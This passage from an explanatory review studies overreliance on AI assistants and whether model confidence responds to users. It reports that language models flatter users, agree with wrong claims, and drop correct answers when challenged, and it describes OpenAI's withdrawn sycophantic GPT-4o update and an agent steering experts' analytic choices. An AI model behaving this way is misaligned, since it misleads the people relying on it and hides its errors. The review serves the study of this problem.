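| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
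| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People chose whether to ask the AI in experiments 1a to 3. In experiment 4 its advice appeared automatically, and the results were much the same.

Access to the AI almost stopped people from declining to answer. It also made their answers less accurate, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right alone. Yet in experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average with the AI and 30 without it.

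Payment helped a little. Participants in experiment 3 consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't, and they were right more often. Where payment made people more willing to say "I don't know", it did so by about the same amount with and without the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect with the AI. People with the AI still said "I don't know" far less often.

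Paid participants won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 2, those with the AI reported an average confidence of 74 out of 100, so by their own estimates they were right to answer, but they lost about 6 cents a question. Those without the AI averaged only 38, yet still answered four questions in five and lost about 1 cent a question. These averages hide differences between questions, but they suggest that the AI mainly distorted people's beliefs about their chances of being right.

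This evidence supports the premise that trust reduces checking only indirectly. The researchers did not measure trust in the AI or record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere. They offer trust as one possible explanation. Another is that having an answer to hand makes it feel easier to commit to one, and a third is that fluent text suppresses the doubt that would otherwise make someone pause. The AI was also wrong almost every time, and nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same extent when the assistant is usually right, like the analyst's.

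### Analysts who adopted their agent's preferences

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's summary of a randomised trial, describes the assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent keep the important decisions for themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which 50 practitioners of causal inference used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should extend or end an advisory programme for farms.

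There were four choices of method, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of measuring productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, without the participants' knowledge. The German news site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that hidden instructions required the agent to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

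On the four choices of method, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed.

The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller estimated effect, 17 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through its preferences on method. In an exploratory analysis, those assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

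More than half of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When participants later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Neither option was wrong, so none of this is overreliance in the sense of accepting a wrong answer. The 86% measures agreement, and we can't work out a checking rate from it. A participant could have examined every line of the agent's code and then accepted its suggestion on a question that had no correct answer. Similarly, the analyst could check every figure in a report whose approach the assistant chose.

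The trial also gives little support to the idea that trust drives deference. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither trust in AI nor research experience reliably changed how far participants followed the agent. With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. But participants may also have gone along for reasons unrelated to trust, since arguing over two defensible options takes time and may gain nothing. IT之家 also reports that 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

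### When checking less is rational

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the main objection to the complacency research. A person in charge of several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures. Missed failures therefore don't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to calculate how often an ideal monitor would look at each instrument and then show that people look less often.

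For the analyst, the earlier comparison between the cost of a check and what it saves shows what an ideal monitor would do. To turn it into a general rule, let *L* be the loss she avoids by catching an error and *k* the cost of a check, both in minutes. She should check an answer when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* gives the break-even error rate, *k* / (*d* × *L*). Checking is worth her time only when the error rate is higher than this.

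Suppose a user takes three minutes to check an assistant's answer, catches 80% of errors, and saves an hour with each error she catches. Checking saves time overall if the error rate is above 3 / (0.8 × 60), or 6.25%. The assistant is wrong 10% of the time, so a check saves 4.8 minutes on average and she should check every answer. But if she believes the error rate is 4%, she expects a check to save only 1.9 minutes, less than the three minutes it takes, so she stops checking. She expects this to save her 108 minutes over 100 answers, but she loses 180 minutes on average.

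Even a perfectly rational person checks less as her trust rises, so the objection weakens the charge that people are careless but not the premise that trust reduces checking.

The rule also explains why surveys might find little connection between trust and checking. If every answer carries the same stakes, trust affects checking only when it crosses the threshold. An analyst who lowers her estimate of the error rate from 20% to 8% still checks everything, but she stops altogether if she lowers it again to 5%. When stakes vary, checking declines more gradually as trust grows. If she believes the error rate is 10%, she should check any answer where catching an error would save more than 37.5 minutes. If she believes it is 4%, she checks only where it would save more than 94 minutes. She still checks the answers that matter most, so a colleague who sees only how she handles those may not notice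 that her trust has grown.

Checking can also fall while trust stays the same, because *d*, *k* and *L* affect the threshold too:

- **Detection rate.** A novice who would notice only 30% of errors has a break-even rate of 16.7%. She shouldn't check an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, even if she knows exactly how often it is wrong. This could account for some of the superficial reviewing that Ma and colleagues saw among novices.
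- **Cost of a check.** If a deadline makes each check cost the equivalent of five minutes, the break-even rate rises to 10.4%, just above the assistant's actual error rate. The analyst stops checking because she is busy.
- **Loss.** If a client bears half the cost of each error and the analyst counts only her own half, her break-even rate doubles to 12.5%. Not checking is then rational for her and wasteful for everyone together.

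The payments in the film experiments raised *L*, and people relied on the AI less, as the rule predicts. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced overreliance on automated aids.

An experiment that isolated the effect of trust would change what people believe about a system's error rate, keep its actual accuracy, the stakes and the workload the same, and count how often people check it. The flight simulation instead changed the machine's reliability, the film experiments changed whether people had an AI, and the analysts' trial changed which option the agent favoured. The case that trust reduces checking rests on these indirect results, the knowledge workers' own reports, and the fact that a sensible person who trusted the system would check less. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the effect exists, but they don't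 show how many fewer checks people make for a given rise in trust.

The rule considers one answer at a time, so it still leaves out what the analyst learns about *e* by checking, which matters if she will use the assistant for months. Suppose she believes the error rate is 4%, at which she would skip every check under the rule, but she checks all 100 answers in one session anyway. By her own estimate, this wastes 108 minutes. She expects to find about three errors, but at the true rate she will find about eight on average, which should make her doubt her estimate. If she then goes back to checking, she gains 180 minutes in every later session, more than the 108 she expected to waste.

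## Why unnoticed errors leave trust intact

When the analyst checks fewer of her assistant's answers, she learns less about how often it is wrong. This alone would leave her trust unchanged. Her trust would grow only if she took the unchecked answers as a sign that the assistant was doing well. Experiments provide good evidence that trust persists when errors go unnoticed, but much less evidence that it grows.

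### Counting the answers nobody checked

With the same error and detection rates as before, the analyst finds 4 errors on average if she checks 50 answers and 0.8 if she checks 10. What she concludes depends on the error rate she assumes for the answers she skipped. Call this *b*. On average, her estimate of the overall error rate is then

*v* × *d* × *e* + (1 − *v*) × *b*

The first term is the errors she found, as a share of all answers. The second is the errors she assumes are in the answers she skipped.

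| Answers checked | Errors found, on average | Estimate if she assumes skipped answers are right | Estimate if she assumes 4% of them are wrong | Estimate if she assumes they are as bad as the checked ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 50 | 4 | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8% | 4.4% | 8% |

If an analyst counts skipped answers as right and cuts her checks from 50 to 10, she will think the error rate has fallen from 4% to 0.8%. If she instead already believed that 4% of answers were wrong and assumes the same rate for those she skips, her ten checks raise her estimate slightly, to 4.4%, so she still trusts the assistant too much, but no more than before.

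*Constructivist Coding*, a 2007 paper in *Psychological Science*, gives some reason to expect this milder outcome. In a simple decision task, people who saw only a selection of outcomes reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general, rather than just recording what they had seen. The selective feedback did not impair their performance. An analyst who fills in skipped answers with what she already expects would keep her trust without adding to it. However, her skipped answers go into reports, and usually nobody complains, which she may take as a sign of success.

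Complaints would help only a little. Suppose one in ten missed errors eventually leads to a complaint. With 50 checks a session, she catches 4 errors and misses 6, and complaints reveal another 0.6, so she learns of 4.6 in all. With 10 checks, she misses 9.2 and learns of 1.7. The assistant still seems to have improved a lot, and the complaints may come months late.

Careful accounting can't make up for very few checks either. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, ten checks find nothing in 42% of sessions. If only 2 are wrong, they find nothing in 85%, so a session with no errors found is only weak evidence of a better assistant. With 50 checks, those figures would be less than 1% and about 36%.

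### An assistant that was always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice that an adviser is unreliable when nobody tells them the right answers. In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The questions were hard enough that people got about half right, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answers.

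The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, whether true or false. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched. The fourth experiment also used human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions.

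| Experiment | People advised | Learned the right answers? | Adviser | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, adviser half right before | Switched, adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | AI | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | AI | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 420 | Yes | AI | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | | No | AI | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 263 | Yes | AI | 90% | 55% | – |
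| 4 | | Yes | Human | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3 gives the cleanest comparison because participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. They had answered its fifth question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, participants switched to the adviser's answer 67% of the time if the adviser had been right before and 21% if it had never been right. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Switching was more common in experiments 1 and 2, where participants were unsure about the fifth question.

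Some people in experiment 3 saw a one-line hint from the AI instead of talking with it. They followed the hints less often, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed the final hint after four right ones and 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So the failure to learn without feedback doesn't depend on the model's skill at arguing.

Even without feedback, people responded differently to right and wrong advice. When they disagreed with the adviser in the first four conversations of experiment 2, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards they also rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often. Yet they followed it just as readily in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude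 that the adviser is unreliable. Similarly, the analyst might overrule a figure that looks odd but, unless she opens the filing, trust the assistant as much as before.

Two earlier studies, by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung, found that people could judge an adviser's quality without feedback. Their participants had clues, such as wildly implausible numbers or an adviser who confidently agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed the second clue by choosing early questions so that participants were wrong on half of them and the adviser disagreed on half. An analyst who knows her subject would have more evidence, because she could compare the assistant's answers with facts she is sure of.

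The researchers also told participants not to look anything up, so the experiments without feedback show what happens when nobody checks the answers. Participants weren't paid for being right, which may have made them less careful. On the other hand, an assistant that is wrong one time in ten gives its user far fewer clues than one that is always wrong.

### Trust that starts high

The same experiments count against the idea that trust builds up through use. In the first conversation of experiment 4, before the AI had any record, people who disagreed with it switched to its answer 83% of the time. After four correct answers, confirmed by feedback, the figure was 90%, and the rise could have been due to chance. In experiment 2, where nobody received feedback, the rate of switching did not change systematically from one conversation to the next. Jones and colleagues, who had expected people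 to be wary at first and to defer to the AI once it had proved itself, conclude that trust in language models is "lost rather than gained."

There are hints in the data that trust grew. The AI mostly argued for true answers in those first conversations, which made it more persuasive. Compared with first conversations in which it was equally likely to argue for a true or a false answer, switching rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041), though another reasonable comparison gave a weaker result (p = 0.098). In experiment 3, switching to the always-right adviser rose from 65% to 100% over four conversations without feedback, but the 100% figure is based on only 18 cases.

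If trust starts high, the analyst may overtrust the assistant on her first day, before she has seen months of apparently good answers. Failing to notice errors would then mainly keep her from discovering that her trust is too high. This loop is weaker than one that steadily raises trust, but it could do just as much harm.

However, the experiments only partly tested whether trust grows. Participants had no checks to cut back on, so they couldn't find fewer errors as a result and mistake that for an improvement in the adviser. People who already switch 83% of the time have little room to trust more. Five short conversations also can't show whether small changes would add up over dozens of sessions.

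### Checks that miss the error

Errors can go unnoticed even when people check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests missed. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions. Of the 72 tasks with a silent defect, 71 had usable results.

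| How far the participant got | Tasks | Share of the 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28 in all, or 39%.

The largest drop was between checking anything at all and checking something relevant. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

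The checking rate *v* was about 56%, because it includes only checks that could have found the error. Counting every extra check would give 92%. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 40 tasks where they made a check that could have found it, a detection rate of about 0.75.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A check that misses an error can therefore do more harm than no check, because it gives the user a reason to believe the answer. If the analyst's detection rate were 0.4, she would find errors in only 4% of the answers she checked, however many she checked, and she might reasonably take 4% to be the true error rate.

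Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They were no more likely to check beyond the required tests in the second round (92% and 91%), but their checks seemed better targeted. They recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%.

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. This may have taught them that code could pass the tests and still be wrong. One participant had expected to do well on all three tasks, failed one, and checked more thoroughly afterwards in case there was "a trap in the questions." Practice could also explain the improvement, since there was no comparison group that didn't see the results. Some tasks were much harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%, but the improvement remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted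 for this. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second), so people may check better without becoming less confident.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

A shipping accident shows how a fault can go unnoticed through repeated checks for more than a day. On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading without correcting for wind or current.

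The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to recognise that the data were now invalid, so the map on the bridge kept showing the ship on its planned route while the wind and sea pushed it westwards. On the evening of 10 June, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

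The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the position from the same GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the map and never revealed the fault. An officer who noticed the letters on the receiver while reading off the coordinates would have found the problem, but none did. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate, but both now came from the same speed and compass data, so they agreed too. The ship also carried an independent radio navigation system, which showed the correct position at the grounding site. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately comparing it with the GPS.

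The analyst could make the same mistake. If she checks the assistant's summary against a table the assistant extracted from the same filing, the two may agree because the assistant misread the filing once and used the wrong figure in both.

Trust in the map also affected how the officers interpreted what they saw. The chief officer found a radar target roughly where he expected a buoy and assumed it was the right one, but it was probably another buoy about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. He also did nothing when lookouts reported red lights, and then blue and white water ahead.

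The officers had learned from experience that GPS trouble was easy to see, because earlier failures had made the map jump about and set off the alarm. The NTSB thought that after three and a half years of reliable service, the officers may have decided that they no longer needed two independent sources. The second officer had joined the company only that May. As the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) notes, he had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it in routine conditions, so he probably had little practice in recognising faults.

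This is one accident, and investigators studied it because it went badly. They also blamed poor training and equipment design, and they could not measure how much the officers' trust contributed. The case still shows that frequent checks can keep confirming a wrong belief when they rely on the same source as what they are meant to test.

### When people see the error

People usually lose trust when they notice an error, and they may lose more trust in a machine than in a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in a forecasting algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They often choose the human even when they have seen the algorithm do better.

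Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible if the preference lasts until people see the algorithm fail. Experiment 4 of Jones and colleagues fits this. People switched to the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been wrong half the time. For human advisers, the rate fell only from 51% to 45%, which could have been chance. Errors reduced the AI's influence far more, but an AI that had been wrong half the time was still slightly more persuasive than a human who had always been right.

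How much an error lowers trust also depends on how serious it is and when it happens. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people each saw 14 images with an AI's judgement of whether each was dangerous. For most participants, the AI raised one false alarm about a harmless image. Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came on the last image, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came there. The researchers found clear differences between individual groups only among people playing military operators, not among those moderating social media.

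Participants rated their trust right after the last image, so anyone who saw an early error had up to 13 correct judgements to regain trust in the AI. One participant thought the AI was bad at first but later found it "surprisingly really good." Recovery may not always be this easy, since earlier studies of robots have conflicting results on whether early or late errors do more damage. People in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game stayed wary for dozens of rounds, but they had seen five confident errors in a row.

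After a visible failure, people may relax their checking before they regain trust in the AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is only suggestive, because the second group had just six people and participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

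If one correct answer can make a user relax, a wrong answer that looks correct could do the same. An analyst who finds a wrong revenue figure on Monday may check everything that afternoon. By Wednesday, a run of answers she hasn't checked may have reassured her, even though some of them are wrong.

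## Whether the model's confidence responds to the user

The fourth premise is that the assistant's confidence responds to the analyst, for example by rising when she stops objecting. The first three premises could hold even if the assistant never changed.

A user could affect the assistant's confidence within a conversation, across sessions through a memory feature, or over months if the developer trains the next version on ratings from that user and millions of others.

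A direct test would ask a model the same question after a user had praised its earlier answers, criticised them or said nothing, then compare how sure the model sounded with how often it was right. Researchers have instead mostly tested what happens when a user objects, asks for more detail or has a stored profile.

### When the user objects

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models factual questions and responded to each answer with a random challenge, such as "Are you certain about that?" They continued until the model changed its answer, for up to five turns. They calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for each turn.

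The table gives the ECE of the models' stated confidence, in percentage points, for the first answer and after one objection.

| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science) | Natural Questions (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 → 42 | 15 → 32 | 42 → 51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 → 58 | 20 → 35 | 34 → 46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 → 31 | 15 → 20 | 48 → 47 |

Calibration error rose in eight of the nine cases, but it can rise even when a model's stated confidence doesn't. Suppose a model states 80% confidence and is right 75% of the time, a gap of 5 points. If it abandons correct answers when users object, so that it is right only 55% of the time, and still states 80% confidence, the gap grows to 25 points.

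Something like this seems to have happened to Llama. A closer analysis measured Llama's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its own words. Far more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In 24% of the conversations where confidence rose, a right answer had become a wrong one.

Asking "are you sure?" can therefore be a poor check. The model may replace a correct figure with a wrong one, and its stated confidence may give the analyst no warning. But the feedback loop occurs only if she stops objecting, and with these models a user who objected less would have gotten better answers. The models also date from 2024 and were instructed to reply in at most four words, so they had no room to hedge or explain.

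Their internal states did contain information about which answers were reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small separate network, MTCal, to extract it. They grouped the answers at each turn by confidence and worked out the share that were right in each group. The network then learned to predict that share by minimising the average, over all conversations and turns, of

(share right in the answer's group at that turn − predicted confidence)²

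After one objection, MTCal's ECE was between 2 and 9 points in all nine cases. A version trained on pooled data from all turns did much worse, and its ECE rose from 7 to 21 points for Llama on trivia. In one example, a model correctly named Henry IV as the first king of the House of Lancaster and kept that answer through two objections, while MTCal's estimate rose from 65% to 75%. When the model gave in and named someone else, the estimate fell to 44%. The method needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

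Confidence should sometimes rise during a conversation, for example when the user supplies a missing fact. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, found that common ways of estimating confidence neither stayed calibrated from turn to turn nor rose reliably as information accumulated.

### When the user only asks for more

A trusting user is more likely to ask for detail than to object. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether models become more confident as they build on their own earlier answers. Three models each answered 15 questions and then four neutral follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise.

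| Model | Change in stated confidence, turn 1 to turn 5 | ECE at turns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 points | 0.35, 0.12, 0.34, 0.08, 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 points | 0.33, 0.20, 0.33, 0.07, 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 points | 0.36, 0.20, 0.48, 0.06, 0.63 |

Only Claude's change was statistically significant (p = 0.029), and it was in the opposite direction from what the feedback loop predicts. GPT-5.2's calibration error nearly doubled between the first turn and the last, but it did not rise steadily and was at its lowest on the second-to-last turn. GPT-5.2's confidence hardly moved, so nearly all of the change in its calibration error must come from which answers the grader marked as right.

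The control condition gives another reason to doubt the grading. When Gemini answered the same questions five times in separate conversations, its ECE fell from 0.33 to about 0.005 on the second attempt and stayed there. Harshavardhan interprets the drop as natural improvement that a continuous conversation prevents, but a model can't learn from a first attempt it doesn't remember, so noisy scoring is a more likely explanation.

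Fifteen questions can establish very little, since a model that gets 10 of them right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 42% to 85%. Five of the questions were factual, five technical and five open-ended. The models already stated 98% to 100% confidence on the factual and technical ones, so their confidence could hardly rise there. The result therefore depends on five open-ended questions per model. Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points on those and barely changed on the rest. The open-ended questions also had no single correct answer, and marking one differently would change a model's accuracy on them by 20 points.

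The study gives no sign that models in general become more confident when nobody objects, but it is far too small to rule this out for open-ended work. It also included no user who expressed approval, so it did not test the premise that a user's approval makes a model more confident.

### Memory and profiles

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected data on two weeks of real use by 38 American college students. Each student had one continuous chat with GPT-4.1 Mini and sent 90 messages on average.

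The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Sometimes the model first received a student's chat history, and sometimes a short profile summarizing it. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with chat history | Change with profile |
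|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Not all of this increase is a response to the user. Conversations of the same length with nothing about the student in them also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have raised sycophancy more than the profile itself did. The study compared answers with and without two weeks of history, so it can't show whether agreement grew from one day to the next.

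A larger study from Meta makes it doubtful that newer models no longer have the problem, despite GPT-5.1's result. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for synthetic users. It counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another person's profile made little difference. The effect of the user's own profile fell to 3.9 points when about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated maths and science conversation separated it from the message, and to 1.8 points when the user's own earlier conversation separated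 them.

How the user wrote mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who signalled that they didn't want disagreement, and with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it. An analyst who has come to trust her reading of a contract and says so firmly may therefore get less correction than one who asks an open question.

### Why agreement is not confidence

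These studies of memory measured whether the model agreed with the user, but the fourth premise is about how confident the model sounds. Agreement and confidence can vary independently. If the analyst writes that revenue rose by 12%, the assistant might agree confidently ("Yes, 12%"), agree with a hedge ("That sounds plausible, though the filing may have been restated"), or tell her flatly that the figure is 9%.

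Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that agreeableness and hedging rose together. They gave nine models a description of a fictional user and had another model compare the personalised answers with ordinary ones. On questions asking for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and more hedged or deferential in 70%. It was more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%, so the models challenged the user's assumptions more when they had the description.

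In debates, personalised answers were usually more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl also had one model, Qwen3 235B, defend a position against another copy of itself for ten rounds. The odds that the defender had switched sides rose by about 65% with each round, and were 2.4 times as high when the challenger argued from invented personal experience. Giving the defender only a profile of the challenger made no detectable difference.

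If personalisation makes an assistant hedge more, memory might even weaken the part of the loop that runs through the model's confidence. Agreement could still strengthen the loop, because the analyst has a reason to open the filing when the assistant contradicts something she believes. If it contradicts her less often, she has fewer reasons to check, however confident it sounds.

The Meta study lists "certainty matching", in which a model adopts the user's level of certainty, as a form of sycophancy. This is very close to the fourth premise, but the study's scores measure whether a model challenged a claim, not how certain it sounded.

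### Training on what users like

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The scoring system often includes a reward model, trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. If people prefer answers that sound confident, the reward model can learn to score those answers higher, and training can then make the chatbot sound more confident.

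People do seem to prefer confident answers, as the usefulness ratings in Fregosi and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment suggested. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models for the same preference by adding expressions of uncertainty to right and wrong answers. A sensible scorer would rank plain right answers first, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers. Every reward model tested scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. The models' accuracy at choosing the right answer dropped by 22.6% on average when that answer contained a hedge.

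Training on such scores gives a model no incentive to express doubt. Suppose it has a 60% chance of being right, and the scorer gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for hedging. The model averages 0.6 points if it sounds certain and 0.5 if it hedges. A scorer based on the Brier score would instead give 1 point minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The model would then average 0.60 points by stating 100% confidence and 0.76 by stating 60%, its actual chance of being right.

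Fixing one bias can also worsen another. Reward models tend to give long answers higher scores, and developers sometimes correct this with a length penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such a penalty removes hedges because they take up words, though the paper doesn't test this directly.

The evidence that human ratings teach models to agree with users is weaker than people often assume. In three large sets of human preferences, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. This preference was often strongest where the user was right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that most earlier evidence is observational and can't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

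AI judges may introduce the problem even when no human is seeking flattery. The Meta researchers had a model write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some guides rewarded answers that "validate" users' views or avoid correcting users who are wrong. A small model ended with an inappropriate-agreement rate of 39.9% when trained on guides that emphasised these values, and 36.9% when trained on guides that suppressed them. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000. But the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to produce this result, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

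### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

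OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

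This shows that users' approval can change a model's behaviour within a single update. The model became more agreeable, but OpenAI did not report whether it also sounded surer of its facts.

Ratings could also carry unnoticed errors into training. Suppose the analyst gives a thumbs-up to every answer unless she has found a mistake in it. If she checks all 100 answers, she approves 2 of the 10 wrong ones on average. If she checks only 10 answers, she approves about 9 of the wrong ones. When users check less, their ratings depend less on accuracy and can depend more on tone.

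But this path depends on all users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the analyst's own ratings would have had almost no effect. The assistant would be more confident with her because of how other users had behaved, and it would be just as confident with a colleague who checked everything.

### Growing surer of one's own idea

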